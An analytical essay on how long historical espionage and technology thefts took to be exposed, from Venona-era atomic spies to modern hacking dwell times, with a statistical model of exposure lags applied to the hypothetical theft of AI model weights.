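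Two moles worked inside the CIA while Angleton was in charge of counterintelligence, one for Czechoslovakia and the other for China. Investigators found them only later, so his defenders could point out that nobody had discovered a mole during his tenure. Cram wrote in a review published in October 1993 that these two were the only known moles the CIA had ever had. The FBI arrested a third, Ames, four months later.

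Ames's long career as a spy shows the danger of overreacting to Angleton, though it doesn't vindicate him, since he suspected the wrong people. Paul Redmond, a former head of CIA counterintelligence whom Orleans quotes, says the reaction after Angleton's dismissal in 1974 ruined the agency's counterintelligence and let spies go undetected. Officers became reluctant to believe that their own sources might be false, especially when promotions were at stake.

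### Theodore Hall and evidence that could not go to court

Even a correct identification may not lead to a trial. By about 1950 the FBI knew from Venona that Theodore Hall had spied at Los Alamos. A telegram from November 1944 named Hall and his friend Saville Sax, who acted as his courier. FBI agents questioned the two men in Chicago in March 1951, and both denied spying.

Fuchs and Greenglass had confessed, and prosecutors could use their confessions in court. Without a confession from Hall or Sax, the FBI had only a telegram it wanted to keep secret. Hall moved to Britain in 1962 and worked as a biophysicist in Cambridge. He never faced charges, and the public learned what he had done when he was almost 70.

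The journalist Dave Lindorff has proposed another reason. Hall's brother Edward was a leading missile engineer in the US Air Force, and Lindorff argues that the Air Force wanted to protect Edward's work and so discouraged the FBI from pursuing Theodore. That may have influenced the FBI, but the lack of usable evidence against Hall is enough to explain why he wasn't prosecuted.

In February 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, considered in an internal memo whether prosecutors could use the Venona telegrams. He listed several obstacles:

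- **Hearsay.** A judge might exclude the telegrams, because the Soviet officers who wrote them would not be in court to testify.
- **Gaps and cover names.** Defence lawyers could challenge both the translations and the identifications.
- **Disclosure.** The defence might demand that its own codebreakers examine the telegrams, including those the government had not managed to read.
- **Politics.** The FBI could end up in the middle of a partisan fight in an election year.

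Belmont also worried about telling Moscow how much the Americans had read. He advised against using the telegrams.

Hiding the source of a lead could also weaken a prosecution that relied on other evidence. Venona led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, and in March 1949 agents arrested her as she met a Soviet official in New York. She had summaries of secret FBI reports in her handbag. Two juries convicted her. A federal appeals court thought her guilt was plain, but overturned one conviction because the agents had arrested her without a warrant and the defence had not seen all the wiretap records. Wiretapping also put the other conviction in doubt, and the government eventually dropped the case.

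Secrecy can also affect which charges prosecutors bring. Peter Lee, an American physicist unrelated to Wen Ho Lee, admitted in 1997 that he had discussed classified laser research with Chinese nuclear scientists and had concealed lectures in China about tracking submarines by radar. He spent a year in a halfway house but avoided an espionage charge, partly because the Navy did not want the radar technology discussed openly, according to the Congressional Research Service.

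### Why Venona stayed secret until 1995

The best reason for keeping Venona secret was that work on it continued until 1980. Each new identification might lead to a spy who was still active or to someone who could name others. Publishing the telegrams would have warned these people, and might also have encouraged other countries to check their own ciphers.

Weisband and Philby, however, had told Moscow about the programme by the end of the 1940s. Publication could still have revealed to the KGB which telegrams the Americans had read, but it was mostly Americans who didn't know the programme existed.

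Even President Truman may never have learned where the information came from. According to an FBI memo from October 1949, General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would tell the president about the material if its contents required it. The CIA did not officially join the work until the early 1950s, after the KGB had learned of it.

Venona became partly public in 1986, although it is usually said to have stayed hidden until 1995. Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who had worked with Meredith Gardner, described the breakthrough in a memoir that year. The Center for the Study of Intelligence says that the NSA let him do so in elementary terms after considerable pressure. The telegrams themselves stayed secret until 11 July 1995, when the NSA published the first 49. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a commission on government secrecy, had pressed for their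 release.

The delay protected some investigations, but its last 15 years are hard to justify because by 1980 the telegrams were at least 32 years old. Meanwhile, historians and the public had argued about Alger Hiss and the Rosenbergs without some of the most important evidence.

Governments have also kept a spy's exposure secret as part of a bargain. Anthony Blunt, a former MI5 officer who looked after the Queen's art collection, confessed in 1964 that he had spied for the Soviet Union. The British government granted him immunity from prosecution in return for telling all he knew. He kept his post at court, and the public knew nothing until November 1979, when a book forced Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, to tell Parliament. The bargain let MI5 question Blunt but ruled out a trial.

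### How American agencies notify companies

Today, an agency that discovers a theft may know about it before the company does. The American rules encourage agencies to warn victims but leave the agencies considerable discretion.

Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, is the strictest warning rule for intelligence agencies. It requires them to warn people who face killing, serious injury or kidnapping, but it does not cover stolen technology. Officials can waive the duty if a warning would unduly endanger a source.

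Federal law requires agencies investigating a theft to identify the victims, which can include companies, as soon as they can do so "without interfering with an investigation". A victim cannot sue an agency for failing to provide this information. Because the law is written for criminal investigators, it does not clearly apply to a foreign mole's report that only the CIA holds.

Executive Order 13636, which President Obama signed in 2013, covers computer attacks. It tells the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to issue instructions for producing unclassified reports that identify the target of a threat. Those instructions must take account of the need to protect sources, methods and investigations. Justice and Homeland Security must also set up a process for getting the reports to the target quickly.

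One way to warn a victim and still protect the source is to leave out where the information came from. Under Intelligence Community Directive 209, from 2012, agencies can write a "tearline", a version of a report that omits the most sensitive details so that more people can read it. A company might learn which of its servers an intruder is using without learning that the information came from a mole. This works less well when only a few people could have known the information, because the warning itself may then reveal the source.

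The FBI has a policy that strongly favours telling victims of hacking, under which agents should consider notification "even when it may interfere with another investigation". In practice, the FBI has not always told them. In 2017 the Associated Press interviewed nearly 80 Americans whose email accounts Russian government hackers had targeted, and found only two whom the FBI had warned. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI's records of its notifications were incomplete and unreliable, and that the FBI had not informed all victims of their rights.

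A warning can also fail because the recipient doesn't believe it. When an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee in September 2015 about Russian hackers in its network, the switchboard transferred him to the computer help desk. The technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller was really from the FBI, and did little.

Congress has set a deadline for one narrower situation. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can require internet providers to identify the owner of a vulnerable system connected with critical infrastructure, and it must then notify the owner within seven days. The rule covers exploitable weaknesses, so the agency does not need to have found a theft.

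A company that learns of an attack may have to tell its investors. A rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material, meaning important to investors. If disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the Attorney General can delay it for up to 30 days and then extend the delay.

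### How British agencies notify companies

In Britain most such warnings come from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Organisations can register their internet addresses with its free Early Warning service, which checks them against reports of malicious activity, including some from non-public sources. The NCSC also contacts victims directly. In the year to August 2024 it sent 542 individual notifications about incidents, up from 258 the year before.

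No general law requires the NCSC or MI5 to tell a company about a theft. The statutes set out when they may disclose information. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ may do so when this is necessary for its functions or for criminal proceedings. The Security Service Act 1989 gives MI5 similar powers and also allows disclosure to prevent or detect serious crime. Protecting a company from foreign spies can fall within these functions, so officials are allowed to warn it but can also decide to wait.

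Intercepted messages come with tighter limits. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires agencies to share them with as few people as necessary and generally bars prosecutors from using them as evidence in court. A British company could therefore receive an accurate warning based on an intercepted message but never see the message, even if the thief later went on trial.

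## How long discovery took

Governments took from about a year to more than half a century to get solid evidence of the best-known technology thefts. The public found out up to 64 years after governments did. The table lists the first delay as the exposure lag and the second as the disclosure lag, with "~" marking uncertain dates.

| Case | First theft | Solid evidence | Identification | Public disclosure | Exposure lag (years) | Disclosure lag (years) |
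|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | June 1945 | August 1947 | – | August 1947 | 2 | 0 |
| Alan Nunn May | 1942 | September 1945 | September 1945 | early 1946 | 3 | under 1 |
| Klaus Fuchs | ~August 1941 | ~August 1949 | August 1949 | February 1950 | ~8 | under 1 |
| Julius Rosenberg | ~1940 | 1947 | June 1950 | July 1950 | ~7 | 3 |
| Theodore Hall | ~1944 | ~1950 | ~1950 | 1995–96 | ~6 | ~45 |
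| George Koval | ~1944 | ~1954 | ~1954 | November 2007 | ~10 | ~53 |
| Oscar Seborer | ~1944 | 1955 | 1955 | September 2019 | ~11 | 64 |
| Melita Norwood | ~1935 | 1966 or 1992 | 1966 or 1992 | September 1999 | ~31 or ~57 | 33 or 7 |
| Line X | ~1970 | 1981 | 1981 | 1982–85 | ~11 | 1–4 |
| James Harper | ~June 1980 | 1980–81 | ~late 1981 | October 1983 | ~1 | 2–3 |
| W-88 warhead | by 1988 | 1995 | never | early 1999 | at least 7 | 4 |

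The median exposure lag is seven years. The mean is about nine years if MI5 had solid evidence against Norwood in the 1960s, and about eleven if it had none until Mitrokhin's notes arrived. An outsider has to wait for both lags to pass, and the median total wait is eleven years.

These cases are famous and have usable dates, so they are not a random sample. Some other important thefts can't be dated well enough to include. For example, Frits Veerman's warnings about A. Q. Khan became evidence only gradually, and the files leaked from i-Soon rarely show when a victim noticed anything.

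### How firm the dates are

The National Archives and Time both date the start of Fuchs's spying to 1942, but the GRU telegram that mentions him is from August 1941. The telegram is better evidence because a Soviet officer wrote it at the time. Fuchs received clearance for atomic work in 1941, according to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history blog.

The date of Fuchs's discovery is also uncertain. NSA's *Venona Story* says the FBI identified him from messages that analysts decrypted between 1947 and 1949. The Americans may therefore have had evidence of an unnamed spy up to two years before they had his name, which would shorten the exposure lag to about six years.

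Crediting the wrong source can change a lag even more. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) says that Igor Gouzenko's documents eventually led to Fuchs's arrest. If those documents had exposed Fuchs, the lag would be only four years. But the telegrams identified him, and according to the NSA, Gouzenko's revelations did not directly help the codebreakers.

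Harper's lag of about a year is counted from his delivery in Warsaw in June 1980. Taylor and Snow list him as a spy from 1975, which would make the lag five or six years. But their dates need some care, because they give both 1984 and 1991 as the year Aldrich Ames started spying. The later date can't be right, since in 1985 the CIA was already losing the agents he had betrayed.

The 11 years for Line X are a minimum because they are counted from the creation of Directorate T in 1970, and Vetrov had gone to Paris to buy or steal technology five years before that. Norwood's lag is 47 years instead of 57 if only atomic secrets count as the theft, because it then runs from 1945 to the arrival of Mitrokhin's notes.

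### From evidence to a name and a headline

Gouzenko and Vetrov supplied evidence and names at almost the same time, but a decrypted telegram often contained only a cover name. By 1947, analysts had found the cover names of Julius Rosenberg and Judith Coplon, and of Greg Silvermaster, who ran a network of Soviet agents. The FBI worked out who Silvermaster was in November 1948. According to the NSA, the FBI identified Coplon in early 1949 and made its final identification of Rosenberg in 1950. Matching a name to the evidence therefore took one to three years in these cases.

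The disclosure lag depended mostly on whether the spy was prosecuted. Nunn May, Fuchs, Rosenberg and Harper were all prosecuted, and the public learned of each within about three years of the first solid evidence. Hall, Koval and Seborer never stood trial, and their disclosure lags are the longest in the table. Governments can't easily hide an arrest, but they have little need to disclose a case they can't or won't prosecute.

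The telegram that exposed Hall was almost 52 years old by the time journalists were questioning his neighbours in Cambridge, according to Cathcart's *Secret messages that unmasked Stalin's spies* (1996).

### How long spies kept going

The largest public study of American spies measures how long they spied. For *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the defence researcher Katherine Herbig used open sources to study 209 Americans. Most had convictions for espionage or a related crime. The rest include people who defected, died or received immunity before a trial, if there was clear evidence against them. Herbig sorted them by the year they began:

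| Began spying | People | Intercepted before passing anything | Spied under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 9% | 20% | 34% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 39% | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 28% | 21% | 33% | 18% |

Among spies who passed information, the share who lasted at least five years was 40% in the oldest group, 42% in the middle group and 25% in the newest. The percentages in the last column fall steadily, which Herbig calls "heartening" for those who hunt spies, but they include people who never passed anything, and there were many more of them in the 1980s. The fall between the first two groups comes from this rise in interceptions.

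Long cases in that group have had the least time to come to light. Someone who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, when Herbig's data end, and someone who began in 2000 but was still undetected in 2015 isn't in the data. Even the last people in the 1947–1979 group had 36 years to be discovered. Several earlier spies, including Marta Velazquez, became known only after the study's previous edition in 2008, and Herbig expects that more cases remain undiscovered.

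The newest group also contains a different mix of crimes. Classic espionage, meaning passing protected defence information to a foreign government, accounts for 78% of it but about 95% of the two older groups. The rest includes leaks to the press and breaches of export controls, which may take more or less time to discover.

A spy's exposure lag can be much longer than his career, so even complete data on career lengths would not measure it. Robert Lipka, the NSA clerk, spied for nine years, from 1965 to 1974, by Taylor and Snow's count. Mitrokhin's notes, which led the FBI to him, reached the British in 1992, about 27 years after he began spying. Lipka's last contact with Soviet intelligence was 22 years before his arrest, according to *Treason 101*.

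Exposure can also come before the spying ends. If MI5's 1966 conclusion counts as solid evidence, Norwood's exposure lag ended about six years before she stopped spying.

### How spies were caught

*Treason 101* lists four main ways in which spies are detected:

- **Sources inside the foreign service.** A defector, a mole or another friendly source names the spy.
- **Routine monitoring.** Counterintelligence officers watch known foreign officers and notice who contacts them.
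- **A friend or spouse.** Someone close to the spy becomes suspicious or learns the secret, and tells the authorities.
- **The spy's own mistakes.** Examples are boasting and sudden spending.

The guide gives a figure only for inside sources, about half. The four ways also overlap. Harper's case involved a mole, his own approach to the CIA and a telephone tap, so anyone counting cases has to decide which of these "caught" him.

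Many of the arrested spies had not been spying for long. Of the cleared Americans in the guide's 20-year count, 47% had been spying for less than a year. Wood and Wiskoff describe an earlier study of 54 people with links to the Defense Department, convicted between 1945 and 1987. Most of them had spied for two years or less.

Taylor and Snow studied 139 accused spies using only public information. They discuss electronic surveillance, physical searches and poor technique, but don't count how many spies each of these caught. Their sample also leaves out some known spies. William Weisband, who betrayed the Venona programme, is missing because prosecutors never charged him with espionage.

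Some people who tried to pass secrets to the Soviet Union made obvious mistakes. One man talked about selling secrets with a stranger in a bar, who was an off-duty policeman. Another threw a package of classified papers over the wall of the Soviet embassy. The staff thought it was a bomb and called the fire department, which took it away.

Taylor and Snow calculate that 23% of the spies detected from 1945 to 1977 were caught on their first attempt, compared with 38% of those detected from 1978 onwards. They attribute much of the increase to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps. Before the act, presidents or attorneys general authorised these wiretaps themselves, and judges often rejected the resulting evidence. The court approved an average of 530 wiretaps a year from 1980 to 1994, up from the average of 177 a year that attorneys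 general approved from 1965 to 1974.

Other explanations are at least as plausible. Wood and Wiskoff note that the Carter administration decided in 1977 to prosecute espionage more aggressively, and that more inept people may have been trying to spy. Herbig also points out that many of the spies in the 1980s were young enlisted servicemen trying to make money. The later figures fit this explanation better. The court approved about as many wiretaps in the early 1990s as in the late 1980s, yet the share of spies intercepted before they passed anything fell from 39% among those who began in the 1980s to 28% among those who began later.

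### How long hackers stay undetected

Discovery times for computer intrusions are usually given in days. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days between break-in and detection for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before.

The median time to discovery covers two very different kinds of intruder. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that criminals aim for an immediate effect while spies try to stay hidden. Criminals who demand a ransom also have to announce themselves, and 44% of ransomware victims learned of the attack from the attackers. The median for espionage cases was 122 days.

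*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes hackers with suspected links to China who broke into American law firms and technology companies and stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. They placed a malicious program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run normal security software. In several cases they downloaded whole collections of a company's source code.

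IBM's yearly survey found that organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The survey was based on interviews about 602 breached organisations. IBM's figure is higher than Mandiant's 14 days partly because IBM reports a mean, which a few very long cases can pull up, while Mandiant reports a median. The two companies also studied different victims.

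The difference between 14 or 122 days and seven years doesn't show that discovery is now far quicker.

Intrusion figures leave out break-ins that nobody has found. Mandiant's numbers, including the median, come only from cases it investigated in a single year. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years, so the average of 393 days also came from an incomplete set of victims.

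The date of the break-in is often unknown too. Many companies keep their computer logs for only 90 days. By the time they found BRICKSTORM, the records of the original break-in were often gone, and investigators could not establish how the hackers got in. The hackers may have been inside for longer than the earliest surviving trace suggests.

A company that detects an intruder may still not know what he took. Mandiant warns that a company without adequate logs may have to assume the worst about its losses. The exposure lag for a theft ends only when the victim has solid evidence of the theft itself, which may come after the victim discovers the intruder, or never.

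Intrusion figures mostly cover intruders who left traces. Yoder and colleagues report several cases in which the hackers had already removed the BRICKSTORM malware, and investigators found it only in old backups. Without the backups, they might have found nothing. A thief who copies the files once and removes all traces is more like the spies in the table, whose victims mostly learned of the theft from sources on the spies' side.

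The victim's own defences do matter. In 52% of Mandiant's cases the organisation found the first evidence itself, in 34% an outsider alerted it, and in 14% the attackers did. But these figures again cover only the break-ins that came to light.

### How unseen cases shorten the average

Every figure so far leaves out thefts that haven't been discovered yet. The records of recent thefts therefore contain mostly short lags, because the long ones aren't over. A simple model shows how large this effect can be.

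Suppose that 1,000 thefts happen in the same year, and that each has the same chance of exposure in every year afterwards, however old it is. Let θ be the true mean exposure lag and T the number of years since the thefts. The share exposed by then is

1 − e^(−T/θ)

If the true mean time to discovery is 15 years, an undiscovered theft has a little over a 6% chance of being exposed each year. The chance of exposure within ten years is 1 − e^(−10/15), or 49%, so investigators know about 487 of the 1,000 thefts by then.

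The known thefts have a mean lag of far less than 15 years because none of them can have taken more than ten. The exact figure follows from the unseen thefts. Since the chance of exposure never changes, a theft that has stayed hidden for ten years still has an average of 15 to go, so the unseen ones will end up with a mean lag of 25 years. The two groups together must average 15:

0.487 × (mean of the known thefts) + 0.513 × 25 = 15

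The mean of the known thefts is therefore about 4.4 years. For any T and θ, the same reasoning gives

θ − T / (e^(T/θ) − 1)

With θ still at 15 years, the apparent lag grows only slowly towards the truth:

| Years since the thefts | Share exposed | Mean lag of the exposed thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 2.4 years |
| 10 | 49% | 4.4 years |
| 20 | 74% | 7.8 years |
| 30 | 86% | 10.3 years |
| 50 | 96% | 13.2 years |

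After only ten years, the lags of known thefts are little help in estimating the true mean lag. A true mean of 15 years produces an apparent mean of 4.4 years, a true mean of 30 produces 4.7, and a true mean of 60 produces 4.9. These apparent means are almost identical, although investigators would have found 49% of the thefts if the true mean were 15 years and only 15% if it were 60. The share found would easily distinguish these cases, but calculating it requires the total number of thefts, which nobody knows.

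The problem is worse because thefts happen in different years. If they had been spread evenly over the ten years, many would be only a year or two old, and only 27% would have come to light, after a mean lag of 3.0 years.

The model also provides a test of Herbig's encouraging trend. In the two older groups, 41% of the people who passed information lasted five years or more. If nothing changed after 1990, spies carried on until they were exposed, and new ones started at an even rate until 2015, the 2015 cut-off would lower the share of long careers among the known cases to about 31%. That is 15 of the 48 people in the newest group who passed information, whereas Herbig counted 12. A difference of three people is too small to show that counterintelligence had got better at ending long careers.

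### Why the chance of exposure isn't constant

The model's main assumption, a constant chance of exposure, fits real spies badly. Of the 74 Americans who began spying in the 1980s, 53% failed before passing anything or stopped within a year. If the same share had stopped every year, only about 2% would have reached five years, but 26% did. Among those who got through the first year, about 14% a year stopped over the next four.

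The most likely reason is that monitoring catches clumsy beginners quickly and leaves the careful spies. If so, careful spies would be behind most of the thefts still unknown after ten years, and those thefts would stay undiscovered for more than 15 further years on average. The constant-chance formula would then understate the bias.

Age can lower the chance of exposure further, because witnesses die and records disappear. In the last phase of the Venona programme, which began in 1978, analysts issued 39 first-time translations of telegrams that were at least 30 years old. But an internal evaluation in January 1980 concluded that the work should end, partly because such old leads had become so difficult to investigate. Some thefts will never be discovered, so they can't be included in any average of the time discovery took.

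### Many exposures from one source

The model also assumes that each theft's chance of exposure is independent of the others, but exposures often come in groups. NSA credits Venona with exposing Fuchs, Hall, Maclean and several others between 1948 and 1951, and Stiller and Vetrov each exposed many agents at once. For each group, the chance of exposure was low for years and then jumped.

When one source exposes many thefts, how long each went undiscovered depends mostly on when it began. Manfred Rotsch had been spying for 14 years when Vetrov began handing over documents, while an agent whom Line X had recruited in 1980 would have been spying for about a year. The same papers could have exposed both, so the difference doesn't mean Rotsch was better at hiding.

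Exposing thefts in groups does not necessarily change the average share discovered. Suppose one organisation commits 100 thefts in the same year, and only a defector who knows about all of them can expose them. If such a defector is equally likely to appear in any year, and the average wait is 15 years, each theft has a 49% chance of exposure within ten years, as it would if exposed separately with the same average wait. But because the thefts are exposed together, there is a 49% chance that the victims know about all 100 by then and a 51% chance that they know about none.

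So ten years without any evidence would be quite likely even after a hundred thefts. If one defector exposed a hundred thefts, that would be closer to one measurement of how long discovery takes than to a hundred independent ones, because every exposure would depend on when that defector appeared. The table of eleven cases has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because Venona exposed Fuchs, Rosenberg and Hall.

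## What the record implies for stolen AI weights

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing an AI developer's model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A theft could still have happened, because the eleven historical cases took a median of seven years to come to light and a mean of at least nine. If the mean for weights were eight years, a theft in December 2023 would have had a 78% chance of leaving the victim without solid evidence two years later. Once the victim had that evidence, the public might still have waited years to hear about the theft.

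Weights also differ from earlier secrets, and the differences could make the lag longer or shorter.

### A finished product in a few files

Many of the best-known spies delivered secrets for years. Melita Norwood spied for more than three decades, and the HVA's most productive source supplied 5,344 items. Every delivery was another chance for someone to notice a courier or intercept a message. A thief who copies a complete set of weights doesn't need to come back. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on the views of more than 20 experts, warns that one insider could remove years of research "in minutes".

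Stealing a very large model may take longer than minutes. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, slightly more than the sample that i-Soon held from one Kazakh telephone company. Sending a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Noticing a transfer that large is probably the developer's best chance to catch the theft as it happens, unless the thief sends the data slowly or carries it out on a drive.

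Stolen weights also take much less work to use than a stolen design. Tupolev's engineers had the B-29 itself to study and still needed more than 900 factories and institutes to copy it. Weights are already the finished product. The thief needs suitable chips and software to run the model. If the developer's code wasn't stolen too, the thief may have to write that software, but a small team can do it.

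A stolen model can also stay hidden. Observers could see the Tu-4 when it flew, but a model can run in an ordinary data centre, where outsiders see at most its answers. If the thief sold access to the public, the developer could compare those answers with its own model's. If the thief used the model only for hacking or weapons research, the developer would see only the effects, such as unusually capable cyberattacks, which could have other causes.

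Theft of AI weights is easier to discover than past technology theft in one respect, because AI models go out of date quickly and a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again. Repeated thefts would resemble Line X's steady collection more than a single burglary, and each would create new evidence.

### Who on the thief's side would know

Even a well-hidden theft needs people to carry it out, run the model and pay for it. Their knowledge and records would probably look something like this:

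| Group | What they would know | Records they would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers or hackers | The victim, the date and the method | Reports, payments to an insider, server logs |
| Engineers | The model's structure and probably its origin | Code, test results, messages to colleagues |
| Computing staff | That a secret project has very large files and reserved chips | Storage lists, job logs, bills |
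| Users | That the model is better than anything else they have | Prompts, answers, account lists |
| Officials | The purpose and cost of the operation | Budgets, briefings, commendations |

The officials and intelligence officers would make the best sources, because they could link the model to the developer it was stolen from. Users might believe that their own country had built it. A technician who had seen only file sizes could report unusual activity but not that it involved a theft. Someone in Vetrov's position, who assessed what a whole intelligence service had collected, could expose thefts from several developers at once.

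The number of people matters too. Suppose each insider has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming a source for the other side, independently of the rest. With *n* insiders, the chance that at least one does so within a year is

1 − 0.999^*n*

If each insider independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the theft in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 39% with 500 insiders, 12% with 125 and 2% with 20. On average, exposure would take about 2, 8 and 50 years respectively. The 0.1% is invented, and real insiders differ greatly in what they know, but the calculation shows how much a thief gains by involving fewer people.

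### How long a stolen model stays near the frontier

One way to measure a stolen model's useful life is to ask how soon anyone could download something equally good. Some developers publish their weights, and these "open-weight" models follow the best closed ones at a fairly short distance:

- **93 days.** On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. Another, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.
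- **Four months.** Epoch AI, a research organisation, found this average gap in the first months of 2026, using an index that combines many tests of capability.
- **Six to seven months.** Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports this gap for cybersecurity skills, which a hostile state might value most.

The estimates don't conflict, because they cover different dates and skills, and they all suggest that a newly released model keeps its lead over freely available ones for months, not years. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) thought that if the United States alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

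Older secrets usually stayed useful for longer than AI weights do. Soviet assessors thought the F-18 radar documents had saved them five years of development. The FBI identified Klaus Fuchs in late August 1949, eight years after he began spying. That was within days of the first Soviet atomic test, so even this long delay ended at about the time the Soviets had put his information to its main use.

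The useful life of stolen weights can be longer than these gaps suggest. A thief might take a model months before its release. An old model can also still do harm, because one that finds flaws in software will still find them after a better model appears. The thief could remove the model's safeguards, or use it to help build a successor whose benefits would outlast the original.

### Applying the exposure formula

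If a theft has the same chance of being exposed in each year it stays secret, and the mean lag before exposure is θ years, the chance of exposure within *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/θ). This is the formula used earlier for historical thefts, and the table applies it to the useful lives above. The figures are only illustrative because nobody knows the true mean lag for stolen weights.

| Time since the theft | Mean lag of 8 years | Mean lag of 2 years | Mean lag of 6 months |
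|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 3% | 12% | 40% |
| 4 months | 4% | 15% | 49% |
| 6.5 months | 7% | 24% | 66% |
| 1 year | 12% | 39% | 86% |

A mean lag of eight years between theft and discovery is close to the historical record. If the mean fell to two years, the developer would still have only about a one in seven chance of learning of the theft within four months. For an even chance, the mean lag would have to be just under six months.

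Six months roughly matches Mandiant's figures for computer espionage, where the median time to discovery of 122 days implies a mean of about 176 days if the chance of discovery is constant over time. But that median covers only intrusions that were discovered, so the last column probably overstates how quickly a skilled thief would be caught.

Even a late discovery could protect the next model by revealing an insider or a weakness that the thief was still using. It would also show the victim's government what another state could do. But it would rarely come in time to stop the thief from using the stolen model while that model was still among the best.

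### Why exposure might come faster

A thief who uses the model widely has to tell more people about it. A state that gave it to several ministries, or to companies, would soon have hundreds of users and technicians. Some might work for contractors, whose files have leaked more than once.

People in the industry also talk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. In a field that small, colleagues may notice if a company's model improves sharply without the computing power or experiments that would explain it. They would be less likely to notice a stolen model that stayed inside an intelligence service.

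Digital records make it easier for a source to bring out evidence. Vasili Mitrokhin copied files by hand for years, while an engineer today could photograph a screen or copy a project's messages onto a small drive. Scher points out that research tends to leave a paper trail because researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

AI could also speed up the analysis of intercepted messages. In June 1950 Robert Lamphere's list still had 206 cover names without even a tentative match. Software that can process millions of messages could compare each clue with travel records, staff lists and publications far faster than Lamphere and Meredith Gardner could. This would mainly shorten the time between finding evidence of a spy and identifying him, which was one to three years in several Venona cases. It could also expose a theft sooner if an agency already held readable messages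 that nobody had had time to study. AI would not help with messages the agency had never collected or couldn't decrypt.

### Why exposure might come slower

A careful thief would limit the number of people who knew about the theft. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy and a smaller organisation as the obvious ways to defeat a whistleblower programme. These methods suit stolen weights particularly well, because a thief can skip the training that a secret project to build a new model would need, along with its researchers, data and large number of chips.

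AI agents could further reduce the number of people who know about the theft. They could write the software that runs the stolen model, test it and analyse its output, work that once would have required staff. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. They also lack human motives for defecting, such as the wish for a new life abroad or resentment over a missed promotion, which one French officer thought Vetrov felt. But agents produce logs, which might be a fuller record than human staff would have left, and in that case breaking into the project's computers would matter more to a foreign service than recruiting someone.

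Intercepted communications would probably tell investigators less today than the Soviet telegrams did. Venona depended on duplicate pages in one-time pads, and a thief who used modern encryption properly would give codebreakers nothing comparable. A small team could also keep the model on computers with no outside connection and discuss it only in person. Thieves will still make mistakes, but investigators can't count on one as useful as the duplicate pages.

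How soon the theft of a model would be exposed depends mainly on the thief. A company that built a stolen model into its products would probably be exposed much sooner than the historical average, because it would need customers, engineers and an explanation for the model's quality. If an intelligence service shared the model with only a few dozen people, exposure could easily take more than eight years. This second kind of theft is also less likely to appear in any future list of known cases.

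### Two discoveries in 2026

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

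Distillation copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. It leaves the victim with much more evidence than using stolen weights does, because the American developer's servers have to process every request. The agencies therefore advised developers to look for suspicious accounts and unusually heavy use. A thief who had the weights could query the model as often as it liked without the developer knowing.

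The advisory discloses very little about its sources, although Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls its detail about each company "unusually specific". For DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, for example, the agencies list the American models involved and the skills extracted, but they don't explain how they know. A footnote in the DeepSeek section cites only the company's own technical report, for its training costs.

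Much of the evidence could have come from American developers' logs. Those logs would not normally show which Chinese model had trained on a batch of answers, yet the agencies state that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi-K3. The agencies also describe systems that Chinese companies used to check whether American developers had tampered with the answers. They might have learned these things from a human source or a hacked computer, but they could also have inferred them from the Chinese models' behaviour.

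At least one detail of the accusation is wrong. The agencies date one period of DeepSeek's distillation from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the models they list for that period include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. The error doesn't undermine the whole accusation, but it is a reason not to treat precise details as proof when the evidence is secret.

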